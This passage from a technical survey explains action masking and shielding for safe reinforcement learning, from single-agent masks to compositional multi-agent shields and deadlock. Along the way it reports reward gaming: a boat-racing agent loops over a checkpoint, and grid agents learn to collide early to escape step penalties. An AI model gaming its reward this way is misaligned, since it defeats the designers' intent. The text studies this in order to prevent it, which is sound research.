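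The proof covers only updates computed from the masked probabilities. Suppose a programmer samples from the masked policy but computes the update from the unmasked one. On average, the update then raises the logit of each of the three allowed actions by 0.083 and lowers the logit of a₂ by 0.25. But all the actions earn the same reward, so the average change should be zero, as it is when the update uses the masked probabilities.

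Q-learning needs a different correction. When the algorithm looks up the highest Q-value in the next state, Krasowski and colleagues let it consider only the verified actions A_φ(s′):

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over a′ in A_φ(s′)

At position 8 with speed 2, the car's only allowed action is braking. If every Q-value started at 5 and the agent has since learned that braking there is worth 2, then with γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target for a move into this state is 4.5 when the maximum covers all actions and 1.8 when it covers only allowed ones. With the unrestricted maximum, the overestimate would persist because the agent cannot try the masked actions and learn that they are worth less than 5. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* uses the same restriction to keep such optimistic values from spreading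 to earlier states.

With these changes, the masked problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions in some states. An algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary Markov decision processes therefore finds the best policy that obeys the mask. The agent cannot take an action the mask has removed, even if that action is safe and would increase its reward.

### Masks computed from a model

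The hypersonic-flight design applies the deletion procedure to an aircraft with four continuous state variables (altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass). It divides their ranges into about 10,000 cells and allows 20 actions, one for each combination of five angles of attack and four throttle settings. For each cell, it computes the outcome of every action from one representative state and bases the deletions on those outcomes.

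This gives a weaker guarantee for the aircraft than for the grid of cells, because the aircraft is seldom exactly at a representative state. In the car example, suppose one cell covers positions 8 and 9 at speed 2, and position 8 represents both. The mask allows braking in that cell because the car stops in time from 8, but from 9 it crashes. The training procedure for the aircraft includes a reset for runs that break a hard limit, although the flight shown in the results did not break any. The aircraft paper leaves uncertainty in the model to future work.

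*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) has the agent choose from a fixed list of control laws, so no separate mask has to be computed for each state. A control law is a rule that keeps setting the aircraft's controls from its current state. All the laws share a Lyapunov certificate, a function of the state that proves none of them lets the aircraft leave a given safe set. The agent can therefore switch between them in any order, so safety does not depend on its policy and needs no run-time filter. The certificate holds for the nominal model, the designers' best description of the aircraft. The agent also cannot perform any manoeuvre that would require a law outside the list.

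### Masks written as rules about the past

Some constraints depend on what has already happened. In a standard example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must neither run empty nor fill up, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. To determine whether the valve may move, the mask therefore needs both the current water level and the time since the last change.

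*Pure-Past Action Masking*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, gives each action a condition in a temporal logic that refers only to the present and the past. The agent may open the valve if the level is at most 93 litres and close it if the level is at least 4 litres. In both cases, it may change the valve's position only if the valve has been in that position for the last three readings. The thresholds, worked out by hand, allow for how far the level can move before the agent can switch the valve back. Over three seconds, an open valve can add 2 litres a second, raising the level from 93 to at most 99. With the valve closed, the tank can lose 1 litre a second, lowering the level from 4 to no less than 1.

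To evaluate its formulas at each step, the mask needs only the current facts and whether each part of each formula was true one step earlier, not the whole history. Varricchione and colleagues add these true-or-false values to the agent's state. The allowed actions then depend only on the enlarged state, so the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process. They prove that an optimal policy for this process is the best of all policies that obey the mask, including those that use the full history.

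Defining an action mask with past-time formulas takes less computation than building a shield. Building a shield from a specification of future behaviour requires an abstract model of the environment, and the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Past-time formulas enlarge the state space at most exponentially. Given the same information, they can express any restriction that a shield can.

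The saving comes from having the designer work out the condition for each action. The theorem assumes that at least one action is always allowed, and a designer can easily break that assumption by accident. Suppose that opening and closing are the only two actions in the water-tank example. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, and a second later the level is 95. The agent may not choose "open" again, because the level is above 93, and it may not choose "close", because the valve has been open for only one reading. Taken literally, the two formulas leave the agent with no allowed action. Adding an action that leaves the valve as it is would solve this, but that action would need its own condition, or the tank could overflow.

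### Masks learned from experience

When nobody can write down the rules or the dynamics, an agent can learn which actions to avoid. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) first lets the agent fail in a setting where failures do little damage, such as a simulator. It then uses those failures to train a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure after each action. On the real task, the agent draws several candidate actions, discards those whose estimate exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none is left, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimate.

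Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy tried during the second phase stays within the risk threshold, under four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exact.
- An action that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The earlier training covered all the states and actions that come up later.
- Every safe state has a safe action.

They state that their experiments do not make these assumptions. Their simulated agent still fell into lava in about 1% of attempts to cross a narrow bridge, and their four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster. Without the critic, the robot fell about three times as often.

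Discounting is a separate weakness. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure certain to come in 30 steps has an estimate of 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the mask allows the action. The estimate first exceeds the threshold when the failure is 28 steps away, which may be too late to avoid it.

*ProSh* (2025) shows that if the critic's error is at most Δ and costs are discounted by a factor γ, the bound on expected cost loosens by γΔ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, it loosens by 0.99, so if each collision has a cost of 1, the bound allows nearly one more discounted collision in expectation. The extra term vanishes if the critic's error shrinks to zero, as it does for Q-values stored in a table when the agent explores enough. For neural networks, the paper relies on convergence results for very large networks whose weights stay close to their initial values.

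Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the rules fixed and train the system only to recognise the state it is in. In one of their tasks, an agent fills in a Sudoku whose digits are images of handwriting. The agent has the rule against repeating a number in a row or column, but no labels for the digits. Its only feedback is whether a step broke a rule. From this feedback, the system learns to assign a probability to each consistent description of the board. It then takes the most likely description and masks every move that would break a rule under it.

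The method rules out contradictory descriptions, such as two digits in one cell, but it can still misread a 1 as a 7 and apply the correct rules to the wrong board. Across 16 puzzle tasks, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training episodes with the mask contained a violation, and the rate was higher early in training. An unmasked policy-gradient agent broke the rules in nearly every episode on most of these tasks. The mask failed even though its rules were correct. These failures were harmless in puzzles, but in a warehouse a system could similarly mistake a person for a pallet.

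### Errors in the model and the sensors

Even an exactly calculated mask can still fail if the model it is based on is wrong. Suppose the floor under the car is wet, so that any move can carry it one position further than intended. At position 6 and speed 2, the mask allows the car to keep its speed. If it slips, it arrives at 9 instead of 8, still at speed 2, and even braking now takes it to 10. The induction no longer holds because an allowed action led to a state outside the set that the designers had checked.

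*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports errors of this kind. One of its two shield designs predicts the next state with a nominal model and has a critic rate the result. When simulated conditions differed greatly from that model, this shield sometimes intervened needlessly or missed imminent failures. The other design rates the state and action together without predicting the next state. It performed better under changed conditions and outside disturbances, but the model-based design did better as the proportion of random noise in the actions rose.

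Learning the model from data does not by itself solve the problem. After 50 moves without a slip, a learner would estimate the car's chance of slipping at zero, but a true chance of 5.8% per move would produce the same record about one time in twenty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore keeps a range of possible values for each transition probability and allows only policies that are safe for every combination of values in those ranges. The paper proves that the shield allows every policy that meets this condition and no others. The guarantee carries over to the real system if the ranges contain the true probabilities, which the method ensures with high confidence. More data narrows the ranges, so the shield can allow more policies.

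Single estimates can still do well in practice. In most of the environments tested in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield based on a learned model led to about as many violations as an "oracle" shield with the true model. This comparison measures only the effect of using a learned model instead of the true one. A shield with the true model can still permit violations if its specification allows some risk.

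Several methods set such an allowance on purpose. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes actions that keep the next state inside a safe set with probability at least 1 − ε, so the risk of leaving it accumulates over a run. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 kept an agent away from lava on a slippery floor, though a few violations remained. An agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

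A mask also depends on an accurate reading of the system's state. If the car is at position 7 but its sensor reads 6, the mask allows it to keep speed 2. The car moves to 9 and crashes on the next move, even though the model of the car is correct. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses this by starting from a mask for known states and computing the probability that this mask would allow each action, given the probabilities the agent assigns to its possible states. If the agent assigns 0.9 to position 6 and 0.1 to position 7, keeping speed is safe with probability 0.9, and braking is safe in both cases. The designers then have to choose the minimum probability for allowing an action, which makes the hard constraint probabilistic.

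That calculation depends on the agent's beliefs being accurate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) does not require a precise model of how the sensors fail. It aims to show that any action its shield allows will very likely lead to a state from which some policy can stay safe, with a stated probability, for a limited number of steps. In its case study, the agent was less likely to reach unsafe states with this shield than with one that assumed perfect sensors, but the probability was not zero.

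### Masks that allow too little

Designers can protect a mask against slips by allowing for the worst case. For the car on the wet floor, let x be the furthest position the next move might reach, and add one position for each later move needed to stop. For any speed of at least 1, the condition becomes

x + v(v − 1)/2 + (v − 1) ≤ 9

At position 6 and speed 2, the new mask allows only braking. The car is now safe on the wet floor, but it may be unable to do its job. Suppose it has to pick up a load at position 9. The original mask let it get there in two moves, to 8 and then to 9. Under the new mask, a car that never slips must stop at 8 and never reaches the load, because one more move might end at 10.

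The induction proof also holds for a mask that allows very few actions. A safety function that verifies only "wait" meets the proof's conditions whenever waiting is safe, and the optimality theorem for past-time masks then guarantees only the best of the policies that always wait. Krasowski and colleagues therefore add the practical requirement that the check find enough safe actions, quickly enough, for the agent to explore. If it can verify only one or two actions in each state, the agent has too few to compare and cannot learn properly.

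In the extreme case, the mask rejects every action. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rules this out by assuming that from every safe state, some sequence of actions keeps all later states safe. Some environments violate this assumption. Standing still is a safe final state for the car if everything around it is fixed, but not if a forklift or another robot, which may have its own mask, could drive into it. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep their proposition valid when obstacles move and action projection relies on safe final states.

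### Harm outside the action list

A mask can only remove actions that its designers wrote checks for. In the strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used, a command has eight parts, including the unit that acts, the type of action, its direction and its target. Their mask covered only the acting unit and the target of an attack, so the agent could still issue commands that the game rejected. They left out the other parts for simplicity, and a rejected command only wasted a step.

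The same gap can be dangerous when the mask is there for safety. *Pure-Past Action Masking* gives the example of a robot that serves drinks at a party and must not give alcohol to children. The robot cannot tell children from adults, but the mask has that information and blocks "serve" when the robot is holding alcohol in front of a child. This is enough as long as serving is the only way for a guest to get a drink. If the robot could also put a glass down on a table, a child could pick it up even though the mask allowed every action the robot took.

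Varricchione and colleagues also show how well a mask works when its designers know the route to a bad outcome. In a boat-racing game, the agent earns reward for crossing checkpoints in the right direction, and an unmasked agent learned to go back and forth over one of them instead of completing laps. With a mask that allowed each direction only after certain checkpoints, the agent learned to race, but someone had to notice the trick before designing the mask. Designers can penalize an outcome, such as a child drinking alcohol, without foreseeing the route to it, but they need a way to detect the outcome.

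## Theory and tests: why separately masked agents can be unsafe together

The induction proof for masks requires the safety function to check every state that an action can lead to. With one robot on the floor, the next state depends on that robot's action and on chance, but adding a second robot makes it depend on both robots' simultaneous actions. Designers can therefore check each robot's mask separately, find nothing wrong, and still get a collision when both robots run.

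### Two robots and one free cell

Two parcel robots stand on opposite sides of one free cell. Each can enter it or wait, and they move at the same time.

| | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits | Safe | Safe |
| Robot 1 enters | Safe | Collision |

Three of the four joint actions (one action for each robot) are safe. A designer who wants a separate mask for each robot might allow every action that appears in at least one safe joint action. Both "enter" and "wait" pass this test for each robot, so the masks remove nothing, and two untrained robots that choose at random still collide a quarter of the time. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses an abstract version of this example to show that the test is unsound.

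Separate masks are sound only if every combination of the actions they allow is safe. If both masks allow "enter", the robots can enter together and collide, so at least one mask must allow only "wait". The most permissive sound choice lets one robot choose either action and makes the other wait. A stricter designer might treat the other robot as part of the environment and allow an action only if it is safe whatever that robot does. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that neither agent is then allowed to take the risky action. In this example, neither robot ever enters the cell.

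Sound separate masks allow at most two of the three safe joint actions, and the loss grows with the number of robots. Ten robots around the cell have 11 safe joint actions, because either all wait or exactly one enters. Sound separate masks still allow at most two of these, because only one robot's mask can include "enter".

How much reward the masks lose depends on what each robot can observe about the other. Suppose one robot carries an urgent parcel worth 10, the other carries an ordinary one worth 2, and each robot is equally likely to have the urgent one. Only one can deliver in time. A controller that observes both loads always lets the urgent parcel through and earns 10. If the masks always give robot 1 the right of way, the average is 6. If both robots can observe both loads, the masks can give the right of way to whichever robot has the urgent parcel, and the robots still earn 10.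 When every robot observes the whole state, designers can always preserve the best safe joint action by allowing each robot only its own part of it. But they usually have to build the masks before anyone knows which joint action is best.

### One shield for all agents

A central shield avoids the problem by treating all the robots as a single agent that chooses joint actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes one that works by action replacement. At each step, every robot submits its chosen action, and the shield checks whether the joint action leads to a state from which safety can still be maintained. If it does, the robots carry it out. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few robots' actions as possible, and penalizes each robot whose action it changed. At the free cell, the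 shield would replace the joint action only when both robots try to enter, so all three safe joint actions remain available.

The proof is the same as for a single agent. It requires a model, though a coarse one is enough if it captures everything that matters for safety. For a simple corridor, for example, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues modelled only the distance between two agents and how their joint actions change it.

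During operation, the shield needs the joint state and every robot's intended action before any robot moves. Building the shield also takes a lot of computation, because the numbers of joint states and joint actions grow exponentially with the number of robots. With five actions each, two robots have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have about 9.8 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute one for two controlled cars following a third, and stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done.

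### Shields for parts of the floor

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduce this computation by dividing the floor into regions, each with its own "factored" shield. Each shield handles only the robots currently in its region, up to a fixed maximum. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise it stays where it is. Because the crossing may be blocked, the shield for the region the robot is leaving keeps other robots out of its cell until it has left.

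ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove that this arrangement is safe too. The arrangement relies on staying put as a default safe action, which suits a robot on a grid but not one that needs 2 metres to stop. Robots must still communicate with the shields during operation, and neighbouring shields must coordinate at their borders. Brorholt and colleagues add that the method saves little computation unless only a few agents ever interact at once.

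The first tests used four grid maps with two agents and CQ-learning, an algorithm in which agents take each other into account only where they have detected conflicts. Every collision between agents carried a 30-point penalty, with or without a shield. The table shows evaluation results after 1,000 training episodes, averaged over 10 runs.

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, either shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
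|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 0 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 0 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 0 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 0 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

The central shield raised the reward on three of the four maps. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that factored shields sometimes do worse because agents lose time at the borders. On the MIT map, however, agents took about 30 steps with factored shields and about 28 with a central shield. Each step lowers the reward by 1 point, so the delay explains little of the gap in reward.

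They also tested whether larger penalties could replace the shields. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the others, raising the penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions, and it made agents take longer to reach their targets. On two maps, agents facing high penalties stopped trying to reach their targets.

A central shield was infeasible with four agents, but factored shields could still be used. Over 20,000 training episodes, agents without a shield collided about 207 times in one navigation task and 14,419 times in another, while agents with factored shields never collided. The shielded agents earned reward comparable to that of the unshielded agents in the first task and less in the second, where the agents' routes conflicted far more often.

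### Splitting a central shield

In 2022, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis proposed computing a central shield first and then splitting it into individual masks, so that the agents need not communicate while they operate. According to Adalat and colleagues, the procedure starts from one safe joint action in each state and then allows the agents more actions, one at a time, keeping each new action only if every combination of allowed actions is still safe.

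At the free cell, the procedure might start with both robots waiting. Adding "enter" to robot 1's mask is safe because robot 2 can only wait. Adding "enter" to robot 2's mask would then allow the collision, so the procedure rejects it. Robot 1 gets the right of way only because the procedure considered its mask first.

The procedure also has to ensure that each agent can work out the shield's current state from its own observations. When a mask depends on the past, as in the water-tank example, an agent that doesn't know the shield's state may apply the wrong mask.

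The split masks are provably safe, but they never allow more than the central shield and often allow less. Designers also still have to compute the central shield, which takes an exponential amount of computation.

### Guarantees in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute a mask for each agent without a central shield. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which designers build one component assuming that another keeps a stated guarantee.

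The designers put the agents in a fixed order, and each agent's mask may rely only on guarantees from earlier agents. Of the two parcel robots, robot 1 comes first and has to rule out a collision without any help, which it can do only by waiting. The designers then compute robot 2's mask assuming there will be no collision, so robot 2 may enter. Without an order, they could compute each mask assuming the other robot prevents the collision, and both masks would allow "enter".

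The proof adds the masks one at a time. Each mask only removes possible behaviour, so it cannot undo a guarantee that already holds, and all the guarantees hold once the last mask is in place. The agents do not communicate during operation, but the designers have to supply the order and the guarantees, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding the guarantees "an art".

Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car acts at random, and each of the nine cars behind it has its own agent, which observes that car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to control its own gap. The designers therefore start with the last car, whose mask guarantees its gap without any assumptions. They then design the next car's mask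 on the assumption that the last car will not hit it, and so on up the line.

Computing one mask took 6.5 seconds, and all nine cars could use it because they face the same task. In a smaller test with two controlled cars and gaps limited to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the separate masks took 3 seconds.

The shielded cars had no violations in evaluation. Their gaps summed to as little as 26,435 over a 100-second run, compared with 71,871 for masked cars acting at random. Unshielded cars trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent policy-gradient algorithm, received a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. Brorholt and colleagues chose this value by doubling the penalty from 100 until safety began to get worse again. Many of these cars still crashed, and their summed gaps were often above 100,000. The best unshielded policy had a sum of only 16,854, but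 it drove very close to the car ahead and risked a crash.

A second example has ten chemical production units that feed one another. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply customers must not run empty. One of these two cannot meet demand from its outside supplier alone, so its mask works only if the units upstream do not run empty. The designers therefore require every unit to guarantee that it will not run empty. The masks took less than a second to compute, and the units using them reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best policy without masks.

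These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the masks, because the shielded agents also used a different learning algorithm and trained one after another, each with a smaller problem to solve. When a single policy controlled all ten units with the same masks, the cost was 292, about the same as without masks. The lower cost in the chemical plant therefore seems to come largely from how the agents trained.

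### Contracts that the designers check as a whole

Some tasks have no suitable order because each agent's safety depends on the others. Adalat and colleagues handle these with contracts, which give every agent one obligation, such as "robot 2 always waits". An agent's mask may rely on all the other obligations in the contract. To avoid the circular reasoning that would let both robots enter, the method checks the whole contract at once:

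1. It checks that the obligations together imply the overall safety rule.
2. It combines a model of the environment with a monitor for each obligation.
3. It repeatedly deletes every state in which an obligation is broken, or in which the agents cannot all have non-empty masks whose every combination leads to remaining states.
4. It accepts the contract if the starting state survives.

Step 3 applies the deletion procedure used for the car to the agents' separate masks instead of to a single action. At the free cell, it would reject any masks that let both robots enter, whatever assumptions about the other robot each mask is based on.

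An accepted contract still consists of separate masks, so it cannot keep all three safe joint actions at the free cell. The method therefore builds a library of contracts. One might give robot 1 the right of way, and another might give it to robot 2. During training, the agents use one contract for a block of episodes and then switch to another. A bandit algorithm, which balances trying new options against repeating good ones, learns which contract earns the most reward. Agents change contracts only between episodes, so the whole of every episode is safe.

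Adalat and colleagues prove that every accepted contract is safe. They also prove that the best policy in the library is the best safe policy overall, provided some contract allows it, but they do not prove that the bandit algorithm will find that contract. The agents must communicate occasionally during training to agree on a contract and compare rewards, but not afterwards. As with split shields, each agent must be able to work out its own mask from what it observes.

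In one of their tests, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. If its mask has to allow for the others stepping off their plates at any time, the runner can never go through a door. It can go through under a contract that obliges the other two to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

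The method ran on six simulated tasks with two or three learning agents, including a warehouse, a railway and a short line of cars. In three of the tasks, no ordinary separate masks could enforce the chosen safety rule. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate masks, and came close to the reward of a centrally controlled team with a shield. These main comparisons are between shielded agents, and the evidence that the method is safe comes from the proof.

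Finding contracts may be harder than these results suggest. In the line of cars, the search considered 12,001 candidates and accepted 22. In the pressure-plate task, it considered two and accepted one, so that result shows the value of a good contract but is little evidence of whether a search could find one.

### Agents that see only part of the floor

The methods above need each agent to observe enough to work out its mask. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* deals with agents that see only their immediate surroundings and cannot communicate. Designers describe which sequences of states are safe, and a program turns this description into a set of masks for each possible situation. Each agent keeps a list of the situations that fit what it has observed, and may take only actions that its mask allows in all of them.

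If a robot cannot tell whether another robot is waiting on the far side of the free cell, it can take only actions that are allowed in both cases. If "enter" is allowed only when the other robot is absent, the robot has to wait. The shield fails if no action is allowed in every possible situation, for example when one situation allows only "wait" and another allows only "move left".

The table gives results for robots that choose at random among their allowed actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. "View" is how many cells a robot can see in each direction. The cautious shield uses one set of actions for all the situations that may apply, while the permissive shield uses the robots' observations to distinguish between those situations.

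| Robots | View | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reach targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The shielded robots had no recorded collisions, but this count leaves out what would happen after a shield failed to identify a safe action. A real robot would still have to do something at that point. With three robots and a view of one cell, the shield failed in 41.4% of runs. The cautious shield never failed, but it often kept the robots where they were, so few reached their targets.

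The way the masks are built ensures safety as long as no shield fails and the descriptions of movement and observation are correct. The designers can also use a model checker to calculate the highest probability of a collision, and of a shield failure, under any policy. Both probabilities were zero in one small example with two blind robots.

In a further test, two robots were trained with Q-learning on a 3 × 3 grid. Penalties made collisions fall faster during training but did not eliminate them, and the penalised robots reached their targets slightly less often than unpenalised ones. Robots with either shield never collided. Robots with the permissive shield had the highest success rates, whether they had trained with it or received it only afterwards.

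### Masks learned from collisions

All these shields require a model and a safety rule. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis instead train the masks from experience. The agents see the full state, but the only safety information they receive is whether a joint action has just caused a violation.

For each agent i, a neural network gives every action a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the mask allows actions that score above 0.5. The masks are sound if at least one agent's mask rejects its part of every unsafe joint action. To train them towards this, the method combines the scores into one for the joint action:

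F = max(D, lowest of the individual scores Fᵢ)

Here D is the output of another network that sees the whole joint action. Training pushes F towards 1 for safe joint actions and towards 0.01 for unsafe ones. F is never lower than the lowest individual score, so if F is close to zero for an unsafe joint action, at least one agent's score must be too, and that agent's mask rejects the action.

The table shows one solution for the two parcel robots, with 0.01 rounded to 0.

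| Joint action | F₁ | F₂ | Lowest | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot 1 enters, robot 2 waits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot 1 waits, robot 2 enters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both enter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Robot 2's mask rejects "enter", which prevents the collision but also rules out the safe joint action in the third row. During training, D gives that joint action the correct score of 1, so the mismatch does not push robot 2's score for "enter" back up. When the robots operate, they use only their own scores, so they do not need to communicate.

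The method also ensures that every mask allows at least one action. The network gives each action a positive raw score, and the method divides it by that agent's highest raw score in the current state. The highest-scoring action therefore always gets a score of 1 and stays available, however low its raw score was.

This only makes sense if the environment has no dead ends, which are states where every joint action is unsafe. In a dead end, the masks cannot reject every joint action and still leave each agent an action. The training data also record only immediate violations. When the car from the previous section speeds up to position 9, it has not crashed yet, so training would label the action safe. Melcer and colleagues suggest labelling actions that lead to dead ends as unsafe, but leave this to future work.

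They prove that the masks are safe if F correctly scores every joint action. They can only observe in tests whether a trained network does this, and the agents have to cause some violations before the masks can learn to prevent them.

Training the masks alongside the policy also caused numerical errors. The policy could come to favour one action so strongly that it was about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next. If the mask then banned that action, the update to the policy became large enough to cause these errors. Melcer and colleagues therefore stop training from widening the gap between two actions' logits once it exceeds 20, when one action is about 485 million times as likely as the other.

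The tests used two agents on a grid and in two kitchens based on the cooking game *Overcooked*, with 10 trials for each. The learned masks reduced the number of unsafe actions per episode to zero in every environment. On the grid, agents without masks first learned to collide immediately, because a collision ended the episode and so avoided the penalty for each further step. The masks soon blocked this, and the masked agents then earned more reward than the others. In the kitchens, masked agents earned almost as much reward as unmasked agents, which were still colliding late in training. Agents given a large added penalty for collisions failed to learn a useful policy in the kitchens.

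## Theory: why agents that never collide can still deadlock

Two robots that stand still forever never collide, so a mask that only prevents collisions allows it. But a warehouse operator also wants the robots to deliver parcels, and a mask cannot enforce delivery in the same way.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

In computer science, a *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as two robots being in the same cell. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as every robot reaching its goal. Every requirement on how a system behaves over time is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

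When robots break a safety property, they do so at a particular step, and nothing they do later can undo it. There is no such step for a liveness property, because even a robot that has waited for a thousand steps might set off at the next one and eventually arrive.

A mask suits safety properties because it works step by step, removing any action that would cause a violation or make one unavoidable. If nothing else changes, waiting one more step never makes a robot's arrival impossible, so a mask that only prevents violations leaves "wait" available, and the robot may choose it at every step.

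A deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. A robot that has to arrive within 20 steps breaks the rule at step 20 if it hasn't arrived. A mask can enforce the deadline by removing "wait" once the robot has no time to spare, but the designers need a model that predicts how long the trip will take, including delays that other robots cause.

### A lane with one passing bay

A narrow lane has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and a passing bay beside cell 3. Robot A has to get from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1. At each step, a robot can wait or move one cell forward. It can also move between cell 3 and the bay. Neither robot can reverse, and each leaves the lane when it arrives.

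A mask prevents collisions with two rules. No robot may enter a cell that is occupied at the start of the step, and if both robots want the same free cell, A goes first. The robots can then pass each other in eight steps:

| After step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 5 |
| 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 4 |
| 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
| 3 | Bay | Cell 4 |
| 4 | Bay | Cell 3 |
| 5 | Bay | Cell 2 |
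| 6 | Cell 3 | Arrives |
| 7 | Cell 4 | – |
| 8 | Arrives | – |

Now suppose B waits in cell 5 while A drives through cells 2 and 3 to cell 4. The mask allows each move because it takes A into a free cell. But A now needs cell 5, B needs cell 4, and neither can back out, so both robots can only wait.

### Four conditions for deadlock

In 1971, Coffman and others set out four conditions that must all hold for tasks competing for a computer's resources to deadlock. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) applies these conditions to warehouses. In the lane, the cells are the resources.

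| Condition | Meaning | In the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one task can use a resource at a time | Only one robot may be in a cell |
| Hold and wait | A task keeps what it has while waiting for more | A stays in cell 4 while it waits for cell 5 |
| No preemption | Nobody can take a resource from a task that still needs it | Neither robot can reverse out of its cell |
| Circular wait | Each task in a closed chain needs something the next one holds | A needs B's cell and B needs A's |

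The first condition is the collision constraint. The mask also creates the second, because it makes A wait in cell 4 instead of driving into B. The other two hold because the robots have no reverse gear and because of the lane's shape.

A circle of robots, each trying to enter the next one's cell, is not deadlocked if one of them can move elsewhere. When A is in cell 3 and B is in cell 4, each is trying to enter the other's cell, but A can still move into the bay.

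### The cost of waiting and the cost of crashing

Suppose each robot loses 1 point per step until it arrives, and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot that waits for ever has a return of

−1 − 0.99 − 0.99² − … = −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100

Without a mask, A can also drive into B. If a collision carries a 50-point penalty and ends the episode, crashing at the next step has a return of −51, including the 1-point penalty for that step. Crashing is therefore the better choice once the robots are face to face in cells 4 and 5.

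The designers can remove this incentive by raising the collision penalty above 99, but the robots then do best by waiting for ever, which is the same deadlock that the mask produces. The threshold depends on the discount factor. At 0.999, the penalties for waiting for ever add up to 1,000 points, so the collision penalty has to exceed 999. With no discounting and no time limit, they grow without bound, so no finite collision penalty is large enough. If the episode ends after another 30 steps, the penalties for waiting total only about 26 points at a discount factor of 0.99, and a collision penalty of 50 is enough to prevent the crash. A penalty tuned on short training episodes can therefore be too small for robots that run all day.

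With the mask, the robots cannot crash, and their return is −100 whatever they do. A larger reward for arriving makes no difference, because neither robot can arrive. In this example, a penalty alone leads to a crash or a deadlock, depending on its size, and a mask alone leads to a deadlock.

Rewards can still help before the robots get stuck. When A is in cell 3 and B is in cell 5, moving into the bay lets A arrive in six steps, for a return of −5.85, while moving to cell 4 has a return of −100 under the mask. A masked robot that has experienced this deadlock in training can learn to use the bay. But avoiding deadlock is then a soft constraint, which is harder to learn if the discount factor is low. At 0.5, the two returns are −1.97 and −2, which an agent with slightly inaccurate estimates cannot tell apart.

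### A mask that keeps the goals reachable

The designers can repair the mask with the deletion procedure used for the car, this time deleting every joint state from which one of the robots can no longer reach its goal. In the lane, there are only two such states. One has A in cell 4 and B in cell 5, and the other is its mirror image, with A in cell 1 and B in cell 2. The repaired mask therefore needs two more rules:

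- A may not move from cell 3 to cell 4 while B is in the lane ahead of it.
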